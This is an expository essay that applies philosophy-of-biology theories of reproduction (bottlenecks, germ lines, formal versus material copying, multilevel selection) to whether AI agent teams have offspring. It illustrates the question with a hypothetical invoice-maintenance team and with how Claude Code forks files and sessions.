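# What counts as reproduction of an AI agent team

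## What reproduction is, and what an AI agent team is

Reproduction is the making of new living things by existing ones. Evolutionary biology depends on counting it, because to know whether a trait is spreading, a biologist has to know which organism is the parent of which and how many offspring each has had. The counting is easy for humans and fruit flies but can be very hard for strawberry plants, corals, lichens and bee colonies. Philosophers of biology have worked for decades on how to tell a new individual from the growth of an existing one, and a group that has offspring from a group that only gains members.

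A similar problem now arises in software. An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it) run in a loop with instructions and tools, so that it can carry out tasks such as editing files or running other programs. An agent team is several agents with assigned roles, rules for working together and usually some shared files. Developers copy such teams, launch many of them from one written specification, and let them create further groups of agents while they work. Strangers find specifications on the internet and start their own teams from them. Programmers describe all this with words like "fork", "spawn" and "child", which suggest that teams have offspring. That may sometimes be about right, but the programming terms are poor evidence for it.

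### New, made by a parent, and of the same kind

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) starts with a definition close to common sense. Reproduction produces a new individual, one or more specific existing individuals play the main causal part in producing it, and parent and offspring are of the same kind, "broadly understood". He admits that this leaves many questions open, and most of his chapter is about awkward cases. The definition is still useful because each part rules something out.

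Since the individual has to be new, growth does not count. The hard cases are plants. What look like hundreds or thousands of quaking aspens, spread over many acres, can all have grown from one shared root system. The botanist John Harper called each apparent tree a ramet and the whole genetic individual a genet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*, the number of plants often depends on which of the two one means. Strawberries are harder still. A strawberry plant sends out a runner that puts down roots, and the thread between the two plants breaks easily, after which they no longer exchange anything. Godfrey-Smith is permissive about these cases. If a strawberry's ramets vary, pass on their differences and differ in how many further ramets they make, then natural selection can act on them, whether one calls the runner growth or reproduction.

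Reproduction requires specific parents, so something that arises without them is not anyone's offspring. For example, some acacia trees grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. This partnership recurs in much the same form each generation. But each new partnership forms when a new tree and new ants meet, so it has no parent, although the tree and the ants do.

Requiring offspring to be the same kind of thing as their parents excludes waste and artifacts. A spider's web is new and a particular spider made it, but it is not a spider. The requirement has to stay loose, though, because many offspring look nothing like their parents. A leafy fern releases spores, and a spore grows into a small, flat, heart-shaped plant that feeds itself and could pass for another species. That plant produces eggs and sperm, which fuse and grow into a leafy fern. This still counts as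 reproduction, even though the leafy form returns only after two steps.

Godfrey-Smith uses the word "individual" in a relaxed sense. Two individuals can be perfect duplicates and still count as two, provided one can say who came from whom and roughly where one ends and the other begins. Bacteria that divide without mutating are a common example. This matters for software, where a copy is often identical to its original. He also notes that the definition is abstract enough to cover an organism's parts, groups of organisms and even things outside biology. It is therefore fair to ask whether agent teams meet it, though its breadth does not show that any do.

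### Simple, scaffolded and collective reproducers

A reproducer is anything that makes new individuals of its own broad kind, so that lines of parents and offspring form. Godfrey-Smith's *Individuals*, a chapter in a book on the philosophy of biology, sorts reproducers into three kinds.

A bacterium is a simple reproducer. It relies on its surroundings for food and tolerable conditions, but it contains the machinery that copies its DNA and divides the cell.

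A virus is a scaffolded reproducer because it relies on a cell's machinery to reproduce. It enters the cell and induces it to copy the virus's genetic material and build protein coats for new virus particles. Genes are scaffolded reproducers too, since the cell copies the DNA. With a retrovirus such as HIV, the infected cell makes both the genetic material and the protein of each new particle, so none of the parent particle's material ends up in its offspring unless some happens to be recycled. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, in which the parent determines the offspring's form but contributes no material. Retroviruses still have clear lines of descent, pass on small variations reliably and evolve fast enough to be a serious medical problem, so a parent need not have its own reproductive machinery.

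A collective reproducer is a reproducing whole in which at least some of the parts can themselves reproduce, largely through their own resources and without the coordinated activity of the whole. A honey bee colony is a collective reproducer, and so is any animal, whose parts are cells. A bicycle is not a collective in this sense, because its parts cannot reproduce.

Reproduction is hardest to define for collectives. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a buffalo herd that grows and then splits in two. If only the buffalo have reproduced, and "two herds" just describes where they are now standing, then by the same reasoning a human birth is only a great many cells dividing and ending up in a certain arrangement, which hardly anyone wants to say. If the herd has reproduced, it is hard to see why a crowd leaving a stadium by two exits has not. The baby and the half-herd both have parts that reproduce,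 so something else has to distinguish them.

The borders between the kinds are not sharp either. Animal and plant cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Mitochondria still multiply on a partly independent schedule, so the cell has some features of a simple reproducer and some of a collective one. A lichen, which is a fungus and algae living together, does not always reproduce in the same way. Sometimes a fragment containing both partners breaks off and grows, so the lichen looks like a parent. Sometimes the fungus sheds spores by itself, and a new lichen forms only if a spore meets the right algae.

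More than one kind of reproduction can occur in the same event. When a cell divides, its genes also reproduce, and when a human being reproduces, so do cells. A question about offspring must therefore always specify whether it means offspring of the gene, the cell or the body. Which of the three kinds an agent team most resembles, if any, depends on how people build and copy it.

### Three marks, each a matter of degree

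Godfrey-Smith distinguishes the baby from the half-herd by three features: a bottleneck, a germ line and integration. Each comes in degrees.

A bottleneck is a narrow stage, at the extreme a single cell, through which a new collective begins. Every human body starts as one fertilised egg, so growth and development have to begin again from the start, and a small mutation in that first cell can affect everything that develops from it. This is why *Individuals* connects the bottleneck with the idea of reproduction as a fresh start. Ryan explains another consequence in a doctoral thesis on how groups of organisms turn into individuals. Cells that all descend from one egg hardly differ, so selection among them has little effect, and most of the variation lies between bodies. An aspen that sends up a new trunk from its roots goes through a milder bottleneck. The new trunk starts from more than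 one cell, but from far fewer than it will eventually have, so it gets a partial fresh start.

A germ line is the set of specialised parts that alone can found a new collective. In mammals, only a small proportion of cells can give rise to eggs or sperm. Liver and skin cells divide, but by natural processes they never produce another mammal. In a honey bee colony, the queen and the drones reproduce and the workers do not. Oaks separate reproductive parts from the rest much less strictly. Each branch grows from its own tip, keeps the mutations that arise there, and makes its own pollen and ovules, so two branches that split hundreds of years ago are separate evolutionary lines on the same tree. Ryan points out that where a strict germ line exists, a cell's long-term prospects depend on where it sits in the body and hardly at all on its own qualities.

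Integration is how much the parts depend on one another and divide labour. A bee colony is highly integrated, and a school of fish is barely integrated. Some sea anemones fall in between. They form mats in which some members reproduce and others are "warriors" that fight neighbouring mats, but each anemone interacts only with those close to it. Integration and a germ line often occur together, but not always, so *Individuals* lists them separately.

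Ryan compares honey bee colonies with communal sweat bees. The honey bee colony scores high on all three marks, since one queen lays almost all the eggs, her hormones suppress egg-laying in the workers, the workers tend to destroy any eggs that other workers lay, and different castes do different jobs. The sweat bees score low on all three. They share living quarters, but every female can reproduce, there is no narrow founding stage, and nobody specialises. The honey bee colony's bottleneck is in who lays the eggs, not in the number of bees that set out, because a queen leaves to found a colony with a whole swarm of workers.

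Godfrey-Smith combines the marks in a diagram, and *Individuals* contains a simplified version. Each mark is one axis of a three-dimensional space, and each kind of collective scores 0 (low), 1/2 (intermediate) or 1 (high) on each axis.

- Humans sit in the top corner, with a one-celled bottleneck, a separate germ line and high integration.
- Oaks differ from humans in having much less of a germ line.
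- Aspens that spread from their roots differ from oaks in having a wider bottleneck.
- *Volvox carteri*, a green alga that lives in colonies, starts each colony from one cell and has some cells for swimming and others for reproduction, but it is less integrated than an animal.
- Slime moulds are amoebae that live separately in the soil while food lasts. When it runs short, up to hundreds of thousands of them crowd together into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and grows a stalk that scatters some of the cells as spores. That gives them some specialisation for reproduction. Their collective, however, begins when many cells come together, which is close to the opposite of a bottleneck.

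Buffalo herds belong in the opposite corner, low on every dimension. In Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews and replies that shares the book's title, the philosopher Daniel Dennett admired this kind of diagram because it shows partial similarities at a glance without requiring a cut-off. He also thought it incomplete and wanted to add more dimensions, including one that runs from formal copying, in which only structure passes from parent to offspring, to material copying, in which matter does. That addition is reasonable for anything that exists on a computer, since almost all copying there is formal.

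There are two more reasons to handle the marks carefully. Godfrey-Smith offers them only for collectives and says that they do not seem to help with viruses or bacteria. A virus, for example, reproduces without workers or a germ line. Ryan suspects that division of labour is a result of selection among colonies rather than a requirement for it, since bees evolved their castes through a long history of such selection. Bee castes are good evidence of colony reproduction either way. But an engineered team can have an elaborate division of labour from the day someone first writes it down, with no ancestors, so in that case this feature is much weaker evidence of reproduction.

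### Counting members and counting groups

All of this would be a dispute about words if nothing turned on the answer. What turns on it is how to measure success. In evolutionary theory the success of an organism, its fitness, is roughly the number of offspring it leaves. When organisms live in groups, selection can act on the groups as well as on the members, which biologists call multilevel selection, and then one needs a measure of success for a group. There are two in common use. Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, sets them side by side:

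- Under multilevel selection of the first kind (MLS1), a group's fitness is the number of new members it produces.
- Under multilevel selection of the second kind (MLS2), a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces.

The two can disagree. The figures here follow a case of Bourrat's, with ten members in each parent group to make the sums easy.

| Parent group | New groups founded | Members in the new groups, in total |
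|---|---|---|
| A (10 members) | 2 | 30 |
| B (10 members) | 3 | 20 |

A has done better by number of members, and B has done better by number of groups. To fill in the right-hand column, we need to know only which members came from which group. To fill in the middle column, we need to know that particular groups are the offspring of A, rather than of B or of no group. Counting groups therefore depends on everything discussed above, and it is impossible if groups have no parents.

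Philosophers disagree about whether the two counts measure different causal processes. Samir Okasha thinks they do, and uses the counts to describe how single cells evolved into organisms. When cells first begin to cooperate, the two measures of a group's fitness are equal. As the cells specialise, the measures become only proportional. In the end they are independent, and selection of the second kind has taken over. Bourrat argues instead that a group consists only of its members, so over the long run what happens to the group and what happens to its members must show up in each other. Bourrat therefore sees the two counts as incomplete views of one process, which seem independent mainly because the observer does not know how they are related.

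The table shows why Bourrat might be right. A's new groups average 15 members and B's fewer than 7. If every generation repeats the pattern, A's groups grow by half each time while B's shrink by a third, and by the sixth generation B's groups average less than one member each. The pattern has to break down before then, and B is then no longer ahead on either measure. The disagreement can last only if groups can grow without limit and small groups keep founding new groups as readily as large ones. Bourrat thinks this might hold for species, some of which split more often than others, and for little else in biology. He would still keep the distinction, which he thinks is useful in practice, especially for explaining how new kinds of individual evolve.

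His argument is about the long run. Over one generation, or the few months that someone might watch a population of software, the two counts can easily give opposite results.

Ryan is more sceptical and would drop the distinction between growth and reproduction. On his view, fitness measures how much of the world a lineage occupies across space and time, and a thing can gain on its rivals by growing or lasting as well as by having offspring. This view is probably right for someone who cares only about how much computing a line of agents uses, since twelve agents use about as much whether they form one team or three. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether team designs themselves could evolve. *Individuals* gives a test for that, which applies equally to genes, organisms, groups, artifacts and ideas. The things in question must vary, pass on traits in reproduction, and differ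 in reproductive success. A team that only grows does not meet this test, because it has no other team to pass its traits to.

### The parts of an agent team

Whether a new team has a parent depends on what a team consists of. Some parts are text files, and one is a very large program that runs on someone else's computer.

That program is the model. It usually runs on the provider's servers, and the agents reach it over the internet. A single model serves many teams at the same time. Starting another team does not create another model, because the new agents send their requests to the one already running. However, some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and a developer who runs one of these on a private machine can copy it along with everything else.

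The model is surrounded by ordinary software that sends it instructions, carries out the actions specified in its output (opening a file, running a test), returns the results and starts the next round. This software also passes messages between agents. Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes two ways Claude Code can run several agents. In the first, a main agent creates subagents, which report their results back to it. In the second, the members of an agent team share a task list, claim tasks from it and message one another directly. The difference matters for integration because these subagents depend on the main agent and not on each other.

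Next comes the configuration, the written specification of the team. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Teams*, describe it with a compact formula, T = (R, Π, M):

- R stands for the roles, meaning what each agent is responsible for. A team may have a single generalist, or a fixed programmer, reviewer and tester.
- Π stands for coordination. The agents may hand work down a line, for instance, or work in parallel on separate copies of the code.
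- M stands for knowledge management, which covers how the team records what it learns and who gets to see it. Some teams just leave files lying about. Others follow a strict protocol for messages, or keep an archive of past attempts.

In most existing systems, people design all three and fix them before the work begins. Cao and colleagues let a supervising agent redesign them during the work. On one task, writing a fast program for a graphics chip, their system went through more than 100 configurations. The configuration is therefore separate from the model, since either can change without the other.

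Starting a configuration creates a running team, a particular set of agents that each have their own conversation. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes such a team in Claude Code. One session becomes the lead and starts the others, each a full, independent copy of Claude Code with its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The agents share a mailbox for messages and a task list that records which jobs have to wait for others. Two teams started from the same configuration will soon have different conversations.

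The last part is the shared files, which remain after an agent stops and its conversation ends. In the system of Cao and colleagues, the file store remains after every team has ended, and holds the code, the tools for testing it, a document of lessons and a history of the supervisor's decisions. What a new team can take over from an old one depends partly on where the old one wrote it down. For example, the fourth team in a sequence recommended a particular way of doing the central calculation, but the next three teams ignored the advice because it was in the fourth team's own report and not in the common document of lessons. The supervisor then added an agent to collect the findings of all the teams in one file, and required every later team to read it. The following team got that calculation to work in a test, which no earlier team had done.

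For example, suppose a developer sets up a team of four agents to maintain a program that sends out invoices. The planner reads each request and breaks it into steps. The coder writes the changes. The tester runs the program and sends failures back to the coder. The reviewer reads the finished work and accepts it or returns it with comments. All four use the same model, which runs on the provider's servers. The configuration is a small folder of text containing a page for each role, a page on who hands what to whom, and a rule that every agent must add anything it learns to a common notes file.

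After a month of work, the team's configuration may be unchanged, but its notes file has become long and valuable. The file records that one customer needs dates in an unusual format and that a certain test fails spuriously on the last day of the month. The agents' current conversations contain a half-finished repair. Anyone copying this team has to choose which of these to copy. Copying only the configuration produces a team with the same roles but no experience. If the notes file is copied too, the new team starts with what the old one has learned, and with the conversations as well, it could continue the repair.

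If the developer adds eight more coders to this team, there are twelve agents and still one team. If the developer instead sets up two more teams of four, there are also twelve agents, but two new teams and perhaps two offspring. Counting agents cannot distinguish these cases, but the offspring count, the number of new teams credited to a team as their parent, can if one knows which new teams have a parent and which team that is.

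New teams form in four main ways. Forking copies a team's configuration, or the state of a running team, into a version that can then change separately. In a template launch, a developer starts a new running team from a configuration kept for that purpose, and can do so any number of times. In spawning a sub-team, an agent or a team creates another group of agents during its own run, for example when the planner sets up three agents to rewrite the invoice layout. In copying by another developer, someone unconnected to the original team obtains its configuration and uses all or part of it to set up a team elsewhere.

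## How to tell offspring from growth, replacement and lookalikes

The words "fork", "launch", "spawn" and "copy" describe what a programmer does, but they don't settle what the result is. A fork may run beside the original or replace it, and a sub-team may be a new team or just more agents for the old one. Asking the same few questions about every new team works better. These questions come from debates among biologists and philosophers about dandelions, caterpillars, viruses and laughter.

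### New individual or more of the same

In his 1977 article "What Are Dandelions and Aphids?", the biologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended from one act of fertilisation are a single individual, scattered over the landscape. Dandelions can make seeds without sex, so each seedling is a genetic copy of its mother. Janzen compared the whole individual to a very large tree with no trunk. Some of its parts drift as seeds while others grow, flower or die. He thought natural selection could have kept the parts joined, but that scattering suits the way dandelions live. He said the same of aphids, which alternate between sexual and asexual reproduction.

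Godfrey-Smith shows how easily one can be led to the absurd-sounding conclusion that every Red Delicious apple tree in the world is a piece of one tree that once stood in Iowa. Everyone counts an oak as one plant. A grove of aspens growing from shared roots has much the same structure, except that the connections are underground, and whether we can see them should not affect the count. Violets differ from aspens mainly in that the runners between the plants are thin and break easily. If a broken runner does not turn one violet into two, it is hard to say why a dandelion's parts have to touch at all. The same reasoning applies to Red Delicious trees, since they were all produced from the Iowa tree without sex.

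The argument depends on the idea that a new individual must differ genetically from its parent. In reply, Godfrey-Smith applies that idea to bacteria. When a bacterium divides without mutating, the two cells have the same genes, so on this view it has only grown. In *Individuals* he imagines two strains in a dish, one of which spreads because it tolerates a toxin that harms the other. This is about as simple as natural selection gets, but if Janzen's principle held generally, it would not be natural selection, because neither strain would have reproduced. The principle would also make identical twins one person growing in two places. Since bacteria do evolve, the kind of reproduction that matters for evolution cannot require offspring to differ genetically from their parents.

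Godfrey-Smith also doubts that the cells of a large organism are literally genetically identical. A human cell contains about 6 billion letters of DNA, and he takes the error rate to be about 3 in 10 billion letters each time a cell divides, so each division adds about 1.8 changes. Two cells whose common ancestor was 40 divisions back would therefore differ by about 2 × 40 × 1.8 = 144 changes. If any genetic difference made a new individual, one human body would contain many individuals.

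This second objection matters little for software, because a copied file usually matches the original exactly. The objection from bacteria matters a great deal, because if offspring had to differ from their parents, an exact copy of a successful configuration could only count as growth, however many people ran it and however much their teams later diverged.

For collectives, *Individuals* uses the bottleneck, rather than genes, to mark out a new individual. Janzen's dandelions and aphids each begin as a single egg cell, so they count as offspring after all, whereas an aspen shoot gets only a partial fresh start. Godfrey-Smith does not require physical separation, since two connected plants may exchange very little. By the same standard, two agent teams can be separate even if both send requests to the same model on a provider's servers.

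The practical signs that an agent team is a new individual are that it has its own conversations and working files, started from something smaller than a whole working team, and can change without the other team changing. Eight coders who join the invoice team show none of these signs, because they work from its task list and write in its notes file.

### Multiplication or replacement

A fresh start is not enough for reproduction. When a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, much of the old body breaks down and the new one grows from what remains. In many animals that go through metamorphosis, most of the body's cells die. This bottleneck is much like the aspen's, so by that test alone the butterfly might count as the caterpillar's child. *Individuals* distinguishes metamorphosis from reproduction by number. A caterpillar can turn into at most one butterfly, so metamorphosis can replace an individual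 but cannot multiply it.

The number of successors matters because a population whose members can each have at most one can only stay the same size or shrink. Some members can do better than others only while it shrinks. Suppose there are 100 agent teams. Each can hand over to one successor, but a quarter fail to do so in each round. There will be 75 teams after one round, then 56, 42 and 32. Good designs may make up a growing share of the remaining teams, but no design can have more teams than it started with. This is selection of a sort, but it can't last long because the teams run out.

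The parent does not have to survive. When a bacterium splits, neither half is the original, but Godfrey-Smith still counts this as reproduction. A parent also does not need to have several offspring, as long as the process can produce more than one. Someone with one child has reproduced, because human reproduction can produce more. The biologist John Maynard Smith preferred the word "multiplication" because of this capacity for increase, and Stephen Jay Gould used "plurification". Godfrey-Smith keeps the word "reproduction", but he grants that the other two have the advantage of implying more than turnover.

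It is hard to say what a software process "can" do, because anyone can copy a file twice. It makes more sense to look at the procedure people actually use. Suppose the developer shuts down the invoice team every Friday and starts four new agents from its saved files every Monday. After a year there have been 52 teams, but never more than one at a time. The same files could have started two teams on any of those Mondays, and if the developer ever does start two, the team will have multiplied. Until then, the restarts only keep the team in operation and shouldn't count as offspring.

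### Whether the parent must hand over material

The philosopher Jim Griesemer has a stricter idea of reproduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, he and others introduced the "reproducer" to generalise the older notion of a replicator, a thing that passes on its structure through copying. His 2000 definition is "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is the piece from which a new organism starts, such as a seed or an egg. Material overlap means that the offspring is made from parts of the parent. Developmental capacity means that the offspring has to develop the ability to reproduce.

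A puppy meets both conditions, since it began as a cell from each of its parents and cannot have puppies for some time. A photocopy meets neither, because its paper came from the tray, not from the original, and it is finished as soon as it leaves the machine. Griesemer wants the definition to exclude such copies. He thinks biological structure reappears in each generation because parents produce organised, developing matter, and that describing reproduction as copying a form leaves this out.

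Godfrey-Smith agrees that material overlap is important in many kinds of reproduction, but he does not require it. His main evidence is the retrovirus, which evolves even though the parent passes no matter to its offspring. A virus can be said to "develop" only by stretching the word. He admits that such reproducers are unusual and depend on others that reproduce in the ordinary way, but he denies that this matters, because nothing in the logic of natural selection depends on matter passing from parent to offspring.

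An even clearer example of his is the LINE transposon, a stretch of DNA that can reproduce in two ways. When a cell copies its DNA as usual, the two strands separate and each becomes half of a new molecule, so half the parent's matter goes into each offspring. But the transposon can also spread by itself. The cell makes an RNA transcript of it, proteins carry the transcript back into the nucleus and cut a chromosome, and the sequence is written into the gap as new DNA. Only the sequence passes to the new copy. Human genomes contain many copies of such elements, and it would be strange to count only those made the first way as descendants.

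Under Griesemer's conditions, no agent team has had offspring, because copying a folder of text to another computer transfers none of the old team's matter, and the new team may be able to start further teams as soon as it exists. Someone who wants to know what is special about living things might well accept that, but it is not much use to someone who wants to know which team designs are spreading, and from where. Godfrey-Smith's view is better for that purpose, since biologists routinely trace the descent of retroviruses without any matter to follow.

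But even formal reproduction can be too minimal to count. A prion, such as the one that causes mad cow disease, is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same type take on its abnormal shape. The supposed offspring already existed with the same chain of amino acids, and got only its fold from its "parent". Godfrey-Smith calls this "very dubious" as reproduction because it looks more like a change in an existing protein. Similarly, a developer who rewrites an existing team's pages to match those of a more successful team makes one team resemble another without adding a team.

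### Where the likeness comes from

If a parent need not contribute any matter, the test for offspring is whether they got their form from the parent. Scholars of culture have argued about this for decades, mostly over memes, which are supposed to be units of culture that spread by copying, as genes do. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber points out that a cultural item can result from an earlier one and closely resemble it without inheriting anything from it.

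In contagious laughter, for example, one person's laugh sets off another's that sounds like it, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, describe the first laugh as a trigger rather than a model to copy.

Aunger's *Conclusion* to the volume that contains Sperber's essay sums up Sperber's three conditions for genuine copying. The original must help to cause the copy, the two must be similar, and the copy must get the information that makes it similar from the original. Contagious laughter meets the first two conditions but not the third. Aunger thinks photocopies and downloaded web pages meet all three. In photocopying, the ink on the original determines the ink on the copy, and the person pressing the button doesn't have to read the page. The original is passive, so the passivity of an agent team's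 configuration is no reason to deny that it can be copied.

Two things might be alike for many other reasons. Aunger goes through the alternatives for people who share a belief or a habit. They may have been born with it, they may each have learned it separately from similar surroundings, or they may have picked it up from tools and buildings that earlier generations left behind. For agent teams, the close equivalents are the model they run on, the task they face and the shared files they find when they start. For example, if two developers who have never met each ask the same model to design a team for maintaining a program, both might well get a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer, even though neither team is descended from the other.

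The philosopher Ruth Millikan's definition of reproduction helps tell these cases apart. It is part of her 1984 theory of biological function, which *In Defense of Proper Functions* defends. She objects that theories that ignore history cannot account for things that are unable to perform their function. A malformed heart, for example, is still a heart even if it cannot pump. A mechanical pump is not a heart, however well it pumps, because on her theory what makes something a heart is what it was copied from. Her theory therefore needs a definition of copying.

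*Meaning naturalised* (2019), a set of course notes on the theory, splits her account of copying into three parts. The original and the copy share some properties, a law explains why they share them, and the copy depends causally on the original. This dependence means that if the original had differed in one of those properties, the copy would have differed in the same way.

This can give different answers for different traits of the same thing. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a student who correctly spells a word in her notes that her lecturer misspelled. She copied the word, because she would have written a different one if the lecturer had. She did not copy the spelling, because she already knew it and would have spelled the word the same way however the lecturer spelled it.

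The example also shows why resemblance is weak evidence of copying. If every student copied faithfully, the mistake would be passed on for ever, but they correct it, so everyone's notes end up with the same spelling. Claidière and colleagues think that much of culture stays stable because people rebuild things in similar ways. Language models may make configurations alike in the same way, when a developer asks a model to tidy up an unusual design and the model turns it into a common one.

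Tyler's *More Memetic Misunderstandings* answers Sperber with the case of a joke-teller who laughs at the punchline. Someone who retells the joke may laugh there too, but in their own way. Tyler says the reteller has copied the idea of laughing at that point, not the sound, and that this no more refutes memetics than DNA's failure to pass on hairstyles refutes genetics. This is a fair answer about the joke, and it fits well with asking Millikan's question one trait at a time. It is less effective against Sperber's main objection, that memetics needs elements of culture to inherit nearly all their relevant properties by copying. There is no reason to expect agent teams to inherit either all their traits by copying or none. A new team may get its rules from an older team and its habits from the model.

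Tyler also points out that if several groups each designed a keyboard from scratch, each would produce a different layout, so the QWERTY layout on two keyboards is a sign of shared history. Arbitrary details are better evidence of descent than sensible ones. If two agent teams both have a tester, that is very weak evidence that they are related. But if both have the same spelling mistake in the reviewer's instructions, almost certainly one came from the other or both came from the same source.

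Millikan's question also helps show which of these it was. *Meaning naturalised* explains that mass-produced items are copies of the prototype behind the production line, not of one another. Scratching one car doesn't scratch the next one off the line, but changing the prototype changes every later car. So two cars of the same model are more like siblings than parent and child.

Millikan argues that a car exactly like the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, but not copied from Chrysler's plan, would not be a 1969 Valiant. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, adds some awkward variations. A perfect copy that counterfeiters sold under the same name would not be a 1969 Valiant either. But if an Australian enthusiast converted a similar car into an exact match, and Chrysler then copied that conversion in its own production that year, the result would be a 1969 Valiant. Matthen concludes that the copying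 behind a car model works differently from the copying behind a species. Ownership and branding help decide what is officially a Valiant, whereas ancestry depends only on what was copied from what. The counterfeit is therefore a descendant of the Valiant, and permission to copy an agent team likewise makes no difference to the copy's parentage.

### The whole or its members

The traits a new team gets from an older one might still be traits of single agents, in which case the agents have been copied but the team has not. Godfrey-Smith's example of Pinot meunier, a traditional champagne grape, helps separate copying the parts from copying the whole, though he uses it for a different purpose.

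The growing tip of a grapevine has three layers of cells, and each layer mostly produces more of itself. Pinot meunier is closely related to Pinot noir, but its outermost layer carries a mutation that the inner layers lack. As a result, the plant is smaller than Pinot noir, has somewhat different leaves and ripens earlier. Growers have propagated it by cuttings for hundreds of years, and each cutting includes all three layers. An outer cell of a Pinot meunier in France is therefore more closely related to the outer cells of one in New Zealand than to the inner cells next to it.

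A cutting preserves the vine's combination of cell layers, which no single cell has, so it can pass on a trait of the whole plant. A seed inherits only the genes of the vine's middle layer, because the pollen and ovules come from that layer.

The same thing can happen with an agent team. If someone copies the invoice team's tester page into a different team, the tester role has a descendant but the invoice team does not. If someone copies all four role pages but invents new rules for handing over work, every role has a descendant, but the old team's way of working has ended. A developer could also keep the rules about who reports to whom and who may write in the notes file, while rewriting every role and switching to another model. That would pass on a trait of the whole team with almost nothing of its members. Millikan's question also works here if one asks it about the arrangement. Had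 the old team's tester reported to the planner, would the new team's tester do so too?

Roles and whole teams can both be copied at the same time. *Individuals* describes some groups whose members evolve quickly while whole groups only occasionally split or die out, and others whose members are so alike that nearly all the evolution happens between groups. So if a role has spread by itself, that success belongs to the role, but teams may still have offspring.

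### The questions in order

To decide whether a new team is an offspring, and of what, one can ask:

1. Is there a new team with conversations and files of its own, or has an existing team grown or changed?
2. Can this way of making teams increase their number, or does each new team take the place of an old one?
3. Where did the new team's features come from? For each important one, had the supposed parent differed, would the new team have differed in the same way?
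4. Do any of the copied features belong to the team as a whole, such as who hands work to whom, or do they all belong to single agents?

Suppose that after a month the invoice team's developer takes on a second program, which prints delivery notes. The developer copies the invoice team's folder, including its notes file, starts four new agents from the copy, and leaves the invoice team running.

The delivery agents are a new team, because they have their own conversations and will add to their own notes, which the invoice team does not read. The procedure can also increase the number of teams, because nothing has replaced the invoice team and the developer could do the same for a third program.

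The third question needs a separate answer for each feature. The delivery team's notes contain the warning about the test that fails on the last day of the month. If the invoice team had recorded a different day, the warning would give that day, so it came from the invoice team. Both teams' testers also write their reports as short lists. No page contains an instruction to do this, and the model would have produced lists whatever the invoice team had done, so the teams are only lookalikes in this respect.

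The role pages are harder to classify, because the developer wrote them before either team existed. The developer copied them from the invoice team's own folder, so any change that the developer or an agent made to a page during the month would have reached the delivery team too. If the developer had used a clean master copy instead, those changes would not have reached the delivery team. The two teams would then be siblings as far as the roles are concerned, and the delivery team would not have the warning about the test.

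Finally, in both teams the tester sends failures back to the coder, not the planner. The delivery team got this rule about how two agents work together from the folder as well. If the invoice team had changed the rule during the month, the delivery team would have started with the changed version. The invoice team therefore has one offspring, although it still has only four agents.

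## Forking a team's configuration

The developer in the last example set up the delivery team by copying a folder and then starting four agents from the copy. Programmers call the copying step a fork. They also use "fork" for copying an agent's conversation while it is at work, which has different results. Here, a file fork is a copy of the files that define a team, and a session fork is a copy of a running conversation.

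### Copying the files

Developers usually keep a team's files in a repository, a folder with a record of every change to it. On GitHub, the main website for sharing repositories, a developer forks one by pressing a button. GitHub then copies the repository and its history to the developer's own account and shows a link back to the original.

A fork copies only the configuration that people have written down. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight kinds of configuration that a repository can hold, based on the documentation of five coding tools. They include context files, which are general instructions that the tool loads in every session, and pages that each define one specialised agent. The researchers found at least one kind in 2,853 of the 32,564 actively maintained repositories they searched. Of the repositories with configuration,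 2,586 had context files and only 131 had pages for specialised agents, usually one or two. The search covered only projects that began before 2024, so projects built around agents from the start may well have more. But forking a typical repository with configuration in this sample would have copied general instructions and no agent team.

Even a folder with four role pages may lack part of the team. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Claude Code writes the list of a team's members when a session starts, deletes it when the session ends, and ignores any such list that a developer adds to the project. Developers can save and reuse role pages, but they have to put the rules about who hands work to whom in the general instructions or in the message that asks for the team. If the invoice team's developer had typed those rules into a message, a file fork would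 copy the roles but not the rules.

Notes can go missing in the same way. The invoice team's notes file is in its folder, so a fork includes it. Claude Code also keeps its own notes, by default elsewhere on the developer's machine, so a fork on GitHub doesn't include them.

A file fork doesn't copy the model either. A role page can name the model its agent should use, and the fork copies that name, but the model stays on the provider's servers. Accounts and passwords should stay with the original developer. Some tools also keep settings outside the files. Galster and colleagues note, for example, that GitHub Copilot's connections to outside tools are set on GitHub's website.

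Someone has to launch the copy to get a second team. In Claude Code, that means signing in to an account, turning on agent teams (which are off by default), opening a session in the copied folder and asking for teammates. The main agent then starts the others, and each of them reads the folder's general instructions and a message from the main agent. Until someone launches it, an unmodified fork of the invoice team is only a second folder of text.

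### Copying a running session

A session is the record of one agent's conversation, including the developer's requests, the model's replies, and every action and its result. Claude Code saves it to disk as the agent works, so a developer can copy it at any point.

Anthropic documents two ways to fork a session. Typing `/branch` copies the conversation so far into a new session with its own ID and moves the developer into it. The original stays on disk, unchanged, and the developer can go back to it. Helper agents still working in the background continue, but they report to the copy. Permissions the developer granted for the session carry over because the same program is still running. The developer can instead reopen a saved session with an option that forks it. This starts a separate program that has the whole conversation but none of those permissions, so the developer has to grant them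 again.

The `/fork` command has changed its meaning. In an older version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it started a helper that had the full conversation so far, did one job and sent back the result. In the current version, `/fork` normally copies the whole session into a new one that runs independently in the background, and a different command, `/subtask`, starts the helper.

None of these commands copies the project's files. Anthropic warns that if a forked agent edits a file, every other session working in the same folder sees the change. If the original agent is halfway through repairing the invoice layout and its fork starts the repair over with a different approach, each will alter the other's work. To prevent this, the developer has to give the fork its own copy of the files.

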